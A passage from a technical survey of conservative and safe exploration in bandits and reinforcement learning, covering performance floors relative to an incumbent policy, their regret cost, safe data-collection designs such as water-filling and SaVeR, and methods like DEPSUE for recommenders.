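The price is limited because the learner needs only so many incumbent rounds. Consider the last round in which it falls back on the incumbent. The check has just failed, so all the incumbent rounds so far, at αμ0 each, have not covered the estimated shortfall from the alternatives. But each alternative can add only a limited amount to that shortfall:

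- If an action is worse than the floor, UCB stops proposing it after about 4L/Δ² tries, where Δ is the gap between that action and the best one.
- If an action beats the floor by an amount a per round, its estimated shortfall after T tries is at most √(LT) − aT. The uncertainty grows with the square root of T and the surplus grows in proportion to T, so the shortfall never exceeds L/(4a).

An action barely above the floor has a tiny a, but UCB gives up on it too, because the best action is clearly better.

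The constants in the proof's upper bound on incumbent rounds are large. Suppose the incumbent is at 0.5, one alternative is at 0.6, three are at 0.4, α = 0.1 and δ = 1/n. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 54,000, which is more than the whole run and so has no effect. For a run of a million rounds, it is about 70,000, or 7% of the run.

### Saving first or saving as needed

Wu and colleagues compare this with BudgetFirst, a version of the Zonlex manager's plan to build up a reserve first. BudgetFirst takes the incumbent action until the budget covers the largest regret UCB could have over the whole run, then runs UCB without further checks. The saving phase lasts about √(nK) / (αμ0) rounds, and taking the incumbent action may lose a good deal of reward in each one.

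The table compares the orders of regret for four alternatives, μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | UCB without a floor | BudgetFirst | Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 2,080 |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 20,080 |

BudgetFirst multiplies the regret by 20, however long it runs. Conservative UCB adds 80.

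Saving first does not have to be this expensive. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that BudgetFirst saves far more than it needs. Suppose UCB's regret after m exploratory rounds is at most c√m. The best action beats the floor by αμ0 + Δ0 per round, where Δ0 is the gap between the best action and the incumbent. After m exploratory rounds, the learner can therefore be below the floor by at most

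c√m − (αμ0 + Δ0) · m.

This expression has a maximum of c² / (4(αμ0 + Δ0)), which does not depend on n. Once the learner has saved that much, it can explore indefinitely. With the same simplifications as in the table and Δ0 = 0.1, the saving phase lasts about 133 rounds instead of 4,000.

Each of those rounds loses Δ0 compared with the best action, and c² is proportional to K apart from logarithmic factors. The price of the floor is therefore of order

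KΔ0 / (αμ0 · (αμ0 + Δ0)).

The added regret is close to the K/(αμ0) of Wu and colleagues when the incumbent is far from the best action, and close to zero when the incumbent is nearly optimal, because rounds spent on it then lose almost nothing. An operator rarely knows Δ0, so cannot tell when to stop playing the incumbent to build up budget, but Yang and colleagues show that the added regret is only a constant factor larger for an algorithm that checks its budget as it runs.

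The operator may not know the incumbent's mean reward, μ0, either. Conservative UCB can estimate μ0 from the rounds in which it plays the incumbent, then use the upper end of the confidence interval to set the floor. This raises one constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7.

### Why no algorithm avoids the price

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that respects the floor, there is some environment in which its expected regret is at least the larger of

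K / (51.5 · αμ0) and √(Kn) / 7.2.

The second quantity applies to bandits in general, but the first comes from the floor. For example, with 10,000 rounds, four alternatives, μ0 = 0.5 and an allowed loss of 0.1%, the learner may fall behind the incumbent by at most 5 units of reward in total.

Suppose every alternative is worse than the incumbent by 0.2. Each try loses 0.2, so the floor allows 25 tries, or about six per action. Now suppose one alternative is better than the incumbent by 0.2. With a reward variance of 1, as in the proof, six tries are barely enough to notice the difference. A learner that misses it forgoes 0.2 in each of 10,000 rounds, or 2,000 in all. The lower bound for this case is about 155, compared with 28 for a bandit without a floor.

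With a larger allowed loss, the general lower bound for bandits applies instead. In this example the change happens at α = 0.56%, so at the more usual 5% or 10% the floor no longer affects the worst-case lower bound. Yang and colleagues later proved a lower bound that covers more cases and matches their formula above, apart from logarithmic factors.

For a fixed α, a floor therefore delays learning without lowering its long-run rate. Regret per round falls as 1/√n with or without the floor, and the part the floor adds falls faster, roughly as 1/n. After enough rounds, an operator has nearly the same policy and average reward as without the floor.

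This changes if α shrinks as the run gets longer. If α is 1/√n, the extra regret caused by the floor grows as fast as ordinary regret, and if α is smaller still, the extra regret dominates. A company that can lose only a fixed sum, however long it operates, has an α proportional to 1/n, so it can make only a fixed number of bad tries. Wu and colleagues call this case "trivially hard".

Even a fixed limit on total loss can be workable if the incumbent already varies its actions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) studies learners that choose a combination of items and see the reward of each. Its method keeps the expected loss relative to a fixed baseline within a limit that grows only logarithmically with time. The paper also describes a 2025 result for bandits with a constant limit. That result assumes the support condition, that the baseline gives every action a positive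 probability. Such a baseline provides data on every action while it runs, whereas the incumbent of Wu and colleagues provides data on only one.

The floor may also slow learning more if rewards don't follow fixed probabilities. Wu and colleagues adapt their method to a setting where an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards, and the added term then grows with 1/(αμ0)². In the running example, the factor is 400 instead of 20. They leave open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could reduce this factor.

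### The delay in simulations

Wu and colleagues simulated the example with the incumbent at 0.5 and alternatives at 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each setting. When they varied α from 0 to 1 in runs of 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB fell further behind UCB as the floor got stricter. When they fixed α at 0.1 and lengthened the runs, it eventually did nearly as well as UCB. Knowing the incumbent's reward in advance made relatively little difference.

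They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that only has to meet the floor at the end of the run. It had a clear advantage because it could explore early and make up the loss later. The lower bound does not reflect this advantage, since its proof uses only the final total. In the worst case, a floor at every moment slows learning no more, in order of magnitude, than a floor at the end, but in an ordinary case it can slow learning noticeably more.

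Recent experiments measure how much a performance floor adds to regret when the learner sees only preferences. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner shows two items per round and observes which one wins. The better of the two counts towards the floor. In one test, the conservative learner had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one, and its running total never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's. Always showing the baseline item led to 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In another test, the unconstrained learner started at 86% of the baseline and stayed below the floor for about 190 rounds. The conservative learner always stayed above the baseline itself, but had 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's regret. Always showing the baseline item again led to more regret than conservative learning.

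### When actions share features

Conservative UCB has to learn about each action separately, which is impractical for an advertiser with a million combinations of user and advertisement. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues assume that the expected reward is a linear function of d known features, so trying one action gives information about all the others. Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible values for the unknown coefficients. It finds the action with the highest expected reward under the most favourable values, and takes it only if the running total of reward would stay above the floor under the least favourable values.

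The slowdown from the floor now grows roughly with d² instead of the number of actions. For a fixed δ, the number of incumbent rounds has a limit that doesn't depend on the run's length. That limit can still exceed 700,000 rounds, even before a logarithmic factor, with four features, noise of variance 1, α times the incumbent's reward equal to 0.05, and an incumbent that may already be optimal.

Simulations were far more favourable. Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 actions with four features each, took the tenth-best action as the incumbent, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. The conservative algorithm followed the incumbent at first and then converged towards the ordinary one, sooner for larger α. It never broke the floor, while the ordinary algorithm broke it in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

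*Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and stops at some point. The floor again adds a constant. The paper also describes *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), which uses a tighter check so the learner can explore more under the same floor. One version of that method checks the floor only at set times.

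### Expected reward or money in the bank

All these floors apply to expected reward, so a company can satisfy the floor and still run out of cash through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the reward actually received to stay above the floor with certainty. Its algorithm, GenCB, checks whether the total received so far would still be high enough if the next try earned nothing.

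This can allow more exploration, though it might seem stricter. In the running example, GenCB also makes its first try in round 10. If that try earns 1, the learner has a surplus of 1.0 and can immediately make two more tries. Conservative UCB would still count the action as worthless, because one success proves very little about its average. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, with 24 to 144 actions and α between 5% and 15%, GenCB used the incumbent less than Conservative UCB did and had significantly lower regret. The added regret in their theorem does not grow with the length of the run.

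The certainty depends on the incumbent's reward. Du and colleagues assume a known, constant reward, like that of a bank deposit, or at least one within a known range. If the incumbent's reward varies by chance, no learner can be guaranteed to match what the incumbent would actually have earned. A floor on received reward also counts lucky gains toward the exploration budget, so a lucky streak with a poor action lets the learner try it more often. Such a floor protects the company's cash, but users may get a series of poor recommendations.

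Some operators set aside a fixed budget for experiments instead of earning it as they go. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a learner that must identify the best alternative while its total received reward never falls more than B below the incumbent's expected total. The learner cannot use the incumbent to refill the budget. With μ0 = 0.5 and B = 5, it can try an action that yields no reward ten times. The learner also needs a separate limit on the number of tries, because an action better than the incumbent does not deplete the budget on average, and the learner could otherwise sample it forever.

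### Floors for sequences of decisions

A round played with the incumbent policy always adds to the budget in a bandit, but may not in a Markov decision process. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that exploration can leave the system in a state the incumbent would never have reached, where even the incumbent earns little reward. For example, a shop that has experimented with its orders may have empty shelves when it returns to its old ordering rule.

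This makes the floor itself hard to define. Garcelon and colleagues consider and reject three versions:

- A floor on each policy's long-run average reward ignores the state in which the policy starts, so the learner could do badly for a long time and still comply.
- A floor on received reward is impossible to guarantee, since even the best policy can be unlucky.
- A floor on the algorithm's expected reward, averaged over everything that might have happened, is impossible to check from a single run.

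They choose the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies the learner has run, compared with what the incumbent would have earned from the same starting state.

The CUCRL2 algorithm fits a model to all the data, including data from the incumbent. It finds the policy that looks best under favourable assumptions, then estimates that policy's reward under unfavourable ones. If that estimate would keep the running total of reward above the floor, the learner runs the policy for a stretch of steps. Otherwise, it runs the incumbent. Because a policy's value takes time to become clear, the algorithm also has to limit in advance how long each stretch can last.

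Regret over T steps grows in proportion to √T, as it does without a floor. But the number of steps that use the incumbent policy can also grow in proportion to √T, whereas in the bandit it grows at most logarithmically. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out permanent mistakes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this assumption is necessary.

One experiment tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop with room for six items and random demand. The incumbent ordering rule earned 0.565 per month on average, and the best rule earned 0.603. Over 70,000 simulated months and 100 runs, CUCRL2 never broke the floor, and it moved away from the incumbent sooner when α was larger. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster, but when α was small it broke the floor in a significant share of the first 15,000 months.

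The problem is much easier if the system returns to the same starting state after every episode, because one bad episode then has no effect on the next. Garcelon and colleagues show that the number of incumbent episodes is only logarithmic in this case. For an environment with S states, A actions and H decisions per episode, Yang and colleagues later reduced the price of the floor to order

SAH³Δ0 / (αμ0 · (αμ0 + Δ0)),

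where μ0 and Δ0 now refer to whole episodes. They also proved a matching lower bound, so apart from logarithmic factors no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Compared with the earlier bound, the leading factor is smaller by S · H², which is 4,000 for ten states and 20 decisions.

### A floor on every round

A floor on the running total lets a learner offset a bad week with an earlier good month. That does not suit a hospital, where last month's good results do not make up for harm to this week's patients. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) imposes a stricter floor. The expected reward of each chosen action must be at least 1 − α times the incumbent's in that round, so earlier gains cannot offset later losses. If actions share no features, the learner can never try a new one, because any untried action might be worthless. The learner therefore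 depends on shared features, which let it start with actions similar to the incumbent's, as SafeOpt does.

Randomisation makes the rule less strict, just as the music service could move a small share of its recommendations to song C. If the floor applies to the expected reward before the learner draws its action at random, α = 0.1 lets the learner try an unknown action with probability 10% in every round. Conservative UCB starts exploring at the same rate with a budget.

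Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, apply this idea to episodes. Every episode must have an expected reward of at least γ, which is the incumbent's value minus a margin κ. For each episode, their algorithm, StepMix, considers H + 1 policies that follow the incumbent for different numbers of steps and then switch to the policy that looks best under favourable assumptions. StepMix computes a lower bound on each policy's expected reward and finds the earliest switch for which this bound is at least γ. It then mixes that policy with the one that switches a step earlier, so that the mixture's lower bound is exactly γ.

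Suppose γ is 2.2, and the lower bound is 2.3 for switching after two steps and 2.1 for switching after one. StepMix then chooses between the incumbent's action and the new one with equal probability at the second step. If there is so little data that even the incumbent's lower bound is below γ, StepMix runs the incumbent.

The added regret is of order H³SAΔ0 · (1/κ² + S/κ). The lower bound of Yang and colleagues also applies here, because a learner that meets the floor in every episode also meets it in total. That bound has a similar form, so preventing the learner from using surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset later shortfalls adds surprisingly little to the worst-case regret. In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix converged to the best policy without falling below the floor, though more slowly when the floor was higher. An unconstrained algorithm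 fell below the floor in the early episodes.

This result depends on the floor applying only to each episode's expected reward, so an individual episode can still go badly. EpsMix, a second algorithm from Li and colleagues, randomly chooses the incumbent or the new policy at the start of each episode and runs it to the end. The expected reward meets the floor before this choice, but may fall below it once the new policy is chosen. For example, a patient given an untested treatment may have an expected outcome below the floor, even though most patients receive the incumbent treatment.

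StepMix also works if the operator has only records from an unknown safe policy and must first learn a baseline from them. The number of episodes sufficient for this grows with the inverse square of the old policy's margin above the floor, so an operator whose old policy only just met the floor needs far more data.

### When the limit concerns something other than reward

A reward floor becomes less restrictive as the learner improves, since a better policy is further above it. A limit on a separate quantity, such as side effects or false claims, may never become less restrictive, because the most rewarding policy may lie exactly at the limit.

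The known bounds reflect this difference. Li and colleagues compare StepMix with OptPess-LP and DOPE, two algorithms for general constraints. Like StepMix, both start from a known safe policy and, with high probability, never break the constraint. Their regret bounds multiply the main term by 1/κ, where κ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. If the margin is 0.1, the factor is 10, and it does not shrink over time. This is probably because the learner must always stay far enough from the limit to allow for its remaining uncertainty. These are upper bounds, however, so they do not prove that the factor is unavoidable.

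Suppose an episode's expected cost must stay within a limit, a safe policy keeps it below that limit by a margin d, and no episode's cost can exceed L. The learner can then run an unknown policy with probability d/L, and the safe one otherwise, without exceeding the limit in expectation. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), which allows rewards to change adversarially, proves that its algorithm runs each policy it selects for exploration with at least this probability. If the maximum cost is 20 and the margin is 1, the learner waits at most 20 episodes on average to run an exploratory policy. With a margin of 5, it waits at most four.

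## How should the permitted exploration be used?

A performance floor or a risk limit determines how much an operator may explore, but not which actions to try. Two data-gathering policies with the same risk can produce very different amounts of useful evidence. This difference matters most when the allowed loss is small, because the operator has few chances to explore.

### Why mixing in random actions wastes data

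The usual approach is to follow the incumbent policy most of the time and act at random otherwise. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes a company that must keep 95% of its production policy's reward. The company sends 95% of its traffic to that policy and spreads the other 5% evenly over all actions. This is safe even if the random actions earn nothing, but many of them repeat actions that the incumbent already takes often.

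In their example, an incumbent policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the allowed loss α is 20%. The operator knows only that each action's expected reward lies between 0 and 1, so a new policy must keep at least 80% of the incumbent's reward under every possible set of rewards. If only one action earns any reward, the new policy must take that action at least 80% as often as the incumbent does. Any of the three could be that action, so their minimum probabilities are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48.

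| Data-gathering policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Records needed for 1,000 tries of the rarest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10,000 |
| 80% incumbent, 20% random | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 6,800 |
| 55% incumbent, 45% random | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 4,900 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3,800 |

The 55% mixture is the best possible mixture. It can follow the incumbent less than 80% of the time because the random draws also include the actions the incumbent chooses most often. It still wastes probability on the second action, which was not the rarest.

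### Water-filling

Zhu and Kveton's method starts by giving every action its minimum probability. In the example, these minimums total 0.8, leaving 0.2 to distribute. The method adds this remainder to whichever action has the lowest probability at each point. Raising the first action from 0.08 to 0.24 takes 0.16 and makes it level with the second. The two actions then split the last 0.04 equally, so each ends at 0.26. The rarest action now gets 27% more data than under the best mixture.

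In this example, no safe policy can take its rarest action with probability above 0.26. To do so, it would have to take both of the first two actions more often and the third less often. The third is already at its minimum of 0.48, so the policy would fall below the floor if only the third action gave a reward. The same argument works for any number of actions, because after water-filling every action either has the lowest probability or is at its minimum.

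The rarest action matters because 1 divided by its probability is the largest possible importance weight. Zhu and Kveton use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the weighted estimate for any one candidate policy, and the bound is proportional to this largest weight. To reach the same bound, the best mixture needs 61% more records than water-filling. Zhu and Kveton also prove a looser bound that covers all policies at once, so the operator can search the data for the best policy. That bound requires more data as the number of contexts grows.

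The best mixture is also optimal if the incumbent's probabilities take no more than two different values, or if the allowed loss is large enough. In other cases, mixing can choose a new action much less often than water-filling does. The music service recommends songs A and B 80% and 20% of the time and never recommends C. With an allowed loss of 10%, the simple mixture recommends C 3.3% of the time, the best mixture 5.7%, and water-filling 10%.

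### What prior information adds

Water-filling protects against every possible set of rewards, including some that the operator can already rule out. Earlier experiments often give a confidence interval for each action's reward, and Zhu and Kveton use these intervals to allow more exploration. In the worst case for a proposed policy, each action that it takes more often than the minimum earns the lowest reward in its interval, and each action that it takes less often earns the highest. Finding the safe policy that collects the most data on its rarest action is then a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

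Suppose the music service knows that users listen to A 50% of the time and to B 40%, but knows nothing about C. It can then recommend B and C 11.3% of the time each. If it also knows that users will listen to C at least 20% of the time, both shares rise to 17%. If it knows nothing about C and only wants to learn about that song, it can stop recommending B and recommend C 13.6% of the time.

Prior information allows more exploration when the incumbent is worse. Zhu and Kveton compare two cases in which an incumbent takes one action 20% of the time and another 80%, with an allowed loss of 10%. When the 80% action is probably twice as good as the other, the safe design takes the weaker action 33% of the time, compared with 23% for the simple mixture. When the 80% action is probably half as good, the safe design takes each action half the time, as it would without any floor.

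If the policies depend on context, prior information can also allow a policy to fall below the floor for one group of users if it makes up the loss in another. Without that information, the operator has to water-fill separately for each group, because one group might provide all the reward. Even if the average meets the requirement, the operator may not want a single group to bear the losses from exploration.

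With thousands of actions, even the best design can try the rarest one only a tiny fraction of the time. Shared features help, as they do in the conservative linear bandit. The operator then minimises the uncertainty about the least certain action, which may not be the rarest. Without a floor, the lowest achievable value of Zhu and Kveton's measure of uncertainty is the number of actions if they share no features, and the number of features if the reward is linear in them. For 100 actions with four features each, it falls from 100 to 4.

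In Zhu and Kveton's simulations with 100 actions, their safe design never broke the floor and gave more precise estimates than a mixture. On a set of handwritten digits, it was nearly as precise as a design with no floor, and they conclude that safety may reduce precision only slightly on real data. But they drew the incumbent's probabilities at random in these tests. A random incumbent is usually mediocre, which leaves plenty of room to explore. A company's production policy is probably much better and so would leave less.

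### Gathering data to judge a particular candidate

Water-filling suits an operator who does not yet know which policy the data will be used to evaluate. If there is already a candidate policy, the operator can concentrate exploration on the actions it would take.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study this problem for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the operator knows nothing about the candidate or the rewards, uniform random actions minimise the worst-case error. If the operator knows both, the best design takes each action in proportion to

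π(a) · √r(a),

where π(a) is the candidate's probability of the action and r(a) its chance of a reward.

Running a different policy can give a more accurate estimate of a candidate policy's performance than running the candidate itself, and can also produce better results while the data is gathered. Suppose the candidate recommends two songs equally often, and users listen to one 64% of the time and to the other 4%. The best data-gathering policy recommends the songs in proportion to the square roots of these rates, 0.8 and 0.2, so it recommends the first song 80% of the time. The variance of the weighted estimate is then 0.134 per record, compared with 0.224 for running the candidate, so the operator needs 40% fewer records for the same accuracy. Users also listen to 52% of the data-gathering policy's recommendations, compared with 34% of the candidate's.

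This ideal design requires knowing the rewards that the operator is trying to learn. The operator has to use predictions instead, and Douglas and colleagues prove that errors in them increase the variance. They recommend moving each prediction part of the way towards the average for that context. An operator with several candidate policies replaces π(a) with the square root of their average squared probability of choosing a, which gives extra weight to an action that only one of them favours.

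In one simulation by Douglas and colleagues, a candidate policy chose with equal probability among the ten best of 10,000 items. A data-gathering policy that did the same among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards estimated the candidate's performance about as accurately from 1,000 records as uniform random choice among all the items did from 100,000. But this policy collects no data on any of the candidate's ten items that fall outside the predicted top ten. Douglas and colleagues therefore suggest policies with an adjustable degree of randomness, which favour promising items while continuing to try others.

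Their design has no explicit performance floor. SEPEC, the method proposed in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022), adds one. In its experiments, the data became more informative as the operator accepted more risk, and the floor made the data only slightly less informative when actions shared features. An ordinary A/B test, which sends part of the traffic to each policy, was slightly more informative than SEPEC when the operator accepted very little risk, but it was also fairly likely to break the floor.

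### When decisions come in sequences

In a Markov decision process, the data-gathering policy also has to reach the states where more data would help. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) presents a method for this case that evaluates one given target policy. The total of some measured quantity, such as revenue or a safety score, must stay above 1 − α times what the incumbent policy would have achieved.

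SaVeR averages the observed rewards for each action in each state and combines the averages according to the target policy's probabilities. An action whose reward never varies then needs only one record, however large the reward is. For a single decision, the best share for each action is therefore proportional to the target's probability of taking it times the standard deviation of its reward. For a sequence, the share in state s is proportional to

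π(a | s) · √(σ² + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′)²).

Here σ² is the variance of the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and M(s′) measures how much uncertainty the decisions from s′ onwards contribute. An action with a perfectly predictable immediate reward may still be worth trying many times if it leads to a state with noisy rewards.

Like Conservative UCB, the algorithm runs the incumbent when a cautious estimate of its exploration budget is below zero, and explores otherwise. Over K episodes, it uses exploratory episodes up to about number √K to learn how each action affects the measured quantity. In later exploratory episodes, it follows its current estimate of the best share for each action. In each state it picks the action that is furthest behind its share instead of drawing one at random, so that a series of unlucky draws cannot use up the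 budget.

In some problems, there is no safe way to gather the data efficiently. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this with a three-action example in which the incumbent policy always takes the first action.

| Action | Value counted towards the floor | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (incumbent) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

The operator needs data mostly on action 3, which is also the action that violates the floor. Suppose the target policy takes all three actions equally often and α is 10%. The best allocation would take action 3 in 89% of rounds, but the floor allows at most 25%, and only if nearly all the other rounds go to action 2. A safe learner therefore needs more than three times as many records as the best allocation to reach the same accuracy, however long it runs and even if it knows the variances in advance.

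In such a problem, the extra error compared with the best unrestricted allocation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. In more favourable problems it can shrink in proportion to 1/n^1.5. With 100 times as much data, the extra error is 100 times smaller in the first case and 1,000 times smaller in the second.

Mukherjee and colleagues then assume a condition that rules out problems like this one, and prove that SaVeR achieves the faster rate, which no algorithm can improve on by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Here they compare SaVeR with a safe learner that knows the variances, so the rate does not include the loss caused by the floor. The proof also assumes that the operator knows the transition probabilities and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state.

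In simulations, SaVeR estimated the target's value more accurately than a method that ran the target policy whenever the budget allowed. This also held in a grid world where many paths led to the same state. In two single-decision tests, one on film ratings, SaVeR was more accurate than SEPEC. The other methods ran the incumbent more often than the floor required, leaving part of their exploration budget unused.

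### Deploying several safe policies at once

An operator who wants a better policy usually does not know which candidates the next training run will produce. If one policy has gathered all the data, candidates similar to it are more likely to pass the safety test than equally good ones that behave differently. Cohen and colleagues point out that this bias can keep the search in one region for many rounds.

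Diverse exploration collects varied data by deploying several policies that have all passed the safety test. This works because policies of similar quality can behave very differently. On a grid of 16 squares with the start and goal in opposite corners, for example, two policies of similar quality chose different moves in nine squares. Making a single policy more random would also produce varied data, but too much randomness would lower its reward below the required level.

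For example, suppose approved policy X goes left 90% of the time, approved policy Y goes right 90% of the time, and either move earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. One candidate policy always goes left and the other always goes right. The table gives the per-record variance of each candidate's estimated value.

| Source of the data | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 0.31 | 4.75 |
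| Y only | 4.75 | 0.31 |
| Half from each | 2.53 | 2.53 |

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this arrangement. First, when the candidates are unknown, dividing the records equally among the approved policies is the safest choice in that it minimizes the maximum distance from the division that would make the variances most alike. Second, the average variance over the candidates is the same as when the operator picks one approved policy at random. Diversity therefore gives the candidates a more equal chance without making the average estimate more precise. This can be a disadvantage. If a test required a variance below 1, data from X would let one candidate pass, while the mixed data would let neither pass.

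The second result depends on how the operator computes the weights. Cohen and colleagues divide by the probability under the policy that produced each record. The operator could instead divide by the average probability under X and Y, much as Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture. In the example, this lowers both variances from 2.53 to 0.59, so diverse data can improve the average estimate too.

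In each round, the algorithm divides a fixed number of episodes equally among the approved policies. It trains one candidate on all the training records and the others on random resamples of them, so that the candidates differ. It then runs the safety test on each candidate using separate records, and those that pass become the next group of deployed policies. If none passes, the current group stays deployed. The level required to pass rises as the deployed policies improve.

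Because the algorithm tests several candidate policies on the same records, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of bad policies among those approved. This is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of approving even one bad policy. The test relies on a normal approximation that can be inaccurate when the weights vary widely.

In 2018, Cohen and colleagues compared this algorithm with one that deployed a single safe policy per round. On the grid, with 40 episodes per round, the diverse version did better from the seventh round onwards and finished with an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.65. It confirmed an optimal policy after an average of 16 rounds instead of 22, or 240 fewer episodes. It did so in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version failed to do so in five runs.

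Total reward over the whole experiment was 12% higher on the grid, but the gains were smaller on two standard control tasks: 5% on mountain car and 3% on acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing upwards. On the control tasks, each candidate followed an earlier policy 90% of the time, compared with 30% on the grid, which probably left less room for diversity. Wrong approvals stayed well below the permitted 5% in all three tasks. Cohen and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as the policies approach the optimum, because fewer good policies remain and they are more alike.

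### Training the policies to differ

Resampling makes policies differ by chance, whereas *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) rewards them for being different. In each cycle, the method fits a model of the environment to all the records so far, trains ten policies in that model, deploys all ten, and adds the new data to the records.

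The training objective for the ten policies combines predicted reward, a penalty for unsafe behaviour and a bonus for diversity. The bonus depends on the distance between the two policies with the most similar simulated paths. An average distance would work less well because one extreme policy could raise it while the other nine stayed the same. One policy gets no diversity bonus, so that the operator always has a policy trained only for reward and safety.

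Najib and colleagues describe three ways to keep the policies safe:

- A penalty for every departure from past behaviour is simple, but enough extra reward can outweigh it.
- A soft constraint has no effect while an action is fairly likely under past behaviour and adds a large penalty beyond that point.
- A hard limit changes each action so that certain sensor readings stay within bounds set by an expert. It requires a known linear relation between the actions and those readings.

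The method was tested on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that imitates common difficulties in industrial control. With hard limits, the average cost fell from 216.5 in the original data to 182.7 after four rounds with the diversity bonus, and to 188.9 without it. The version with the bonus had been slightly worse after the first round. Its predicted costs later came closer to the real ones, probably because more varied data had improved the model. With the soft constraint, the average cost after three rounds was 194.0 with the bonus and 196.8 without it.

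This is weak evidence for the bonus. Najib and colleagues repeated each experiment only a few times, and the gap of 6.2 in the first experiment is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 5. All ten policies ran on the system, but the costs describe only the one without a diversity bonus, so they do not show how much the other nine lost while gathering data.

Another weakness of the soft constraint is that it can loosen with repeated use. It treats an action as safe if past policies behaved similarly, so it permits more as the records become more varied. Each round of diverse deployment therefore widens the range of actions permitted in the next, whether or not the new actions turned out well. The method includes no statistical test that would stop this.

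### New items in a recommender

A recommender constantly receives new items that the incumbent policy has never shown. Kiyohara and colleagues' first method, Safe OPG (safe off-policy policy gradient), is designed to find a good policy for such a catalogue in a single update. During training, it repeatedly computes a lower bound on the new policy's reward from a separate set of records. It puts more weight on imitating the incumbent's successful recommendations when this bound is below 95% of the incumbent's reward, and less when it is above.

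Neither step helps new items, because the method has no successful recommendations of them to imitate and recommending them does not raise the bound. This is why the film recommender showed hardly any new films. The check is also less strict than a single final test on fresh records, because its results influence training over 10,000 training steps.

Their second method, DEPSUE, spreads the learning over K deployments and uses the surplus reward from earlier ones, much like an exploration budget. For deployment k, the lower bound on the new policy's reward plus the sum of the average rewards from each earlier deployment must exceed k times the required level. Suppose the incumbent earns 1 and the required level is 0.95. If the first new policy earns 1.05, the second policy's lower bound only has to exceed 0.85. Earlier deployments can also provide the first records of new items.

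In the film experiment, the benefit of repeated deployment depended on the incumbent policy. With the worst of seven incumbents, which earned 65% of the best possible reward, no run with a single update gave new films 10% or more of the recommendations. With five deployments, 15 of 30 runs did, and the average reward rose from 1.04 to 1.25 times the incumbent's. With the best incumbent, no run reached 10% under either plan. Across all incumbents, no run with one or two deployments fell below the floor, but 5 of the 210 runs with five deployments did.

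A harder test used Wiki10-31K, a collection of documents. The policy had to recommend a suitable label for each document from a set of 10,000, of which 2,000 were new. Each incumbent either followed a trained classifier or picked an old label at random, and the poorer incumbents picked at random more often. Each cell below gives the reward relative to the incumbent's, the share of recommendations that went to new labels, and how many of the 30 runs broke the floor.

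| Method | Poor incumbent | Medium incumbent | Near-optimal incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted learning | 0.837; 16.7%; 30 | 0.674; 12.3%; 30 | 0.563; 13.1%; 30 |
| Learning with cautious reward predictions | 0.843; 28.4%; 30 | 0.689; 25.4%; 30 | 0.592; 30.1%; 30 |
| 95% incumbent, 5% random new labels | 0.992; 5.0%; 0 | 0.984; 5.0%; 0 | 0.978; 5.0%; 0 |
| DEPSUE, 1 deployment (Safe OPG) | 1.094; 9.1%; 0 | 1.099; 3.2%; 0 | 1.038; 1.1%; 0 |
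| DEPSUE, 2 deployments | 1.057; 10.0%; 0 | 1.087; 3.6%; 0 | 1.030; 1.1%; 0 |
| DEPSUE, 5 deployments | 1.032; 10.8%; 0 | 1.010; 6.7%; 0 | 0.968; 2.4%; 2 |

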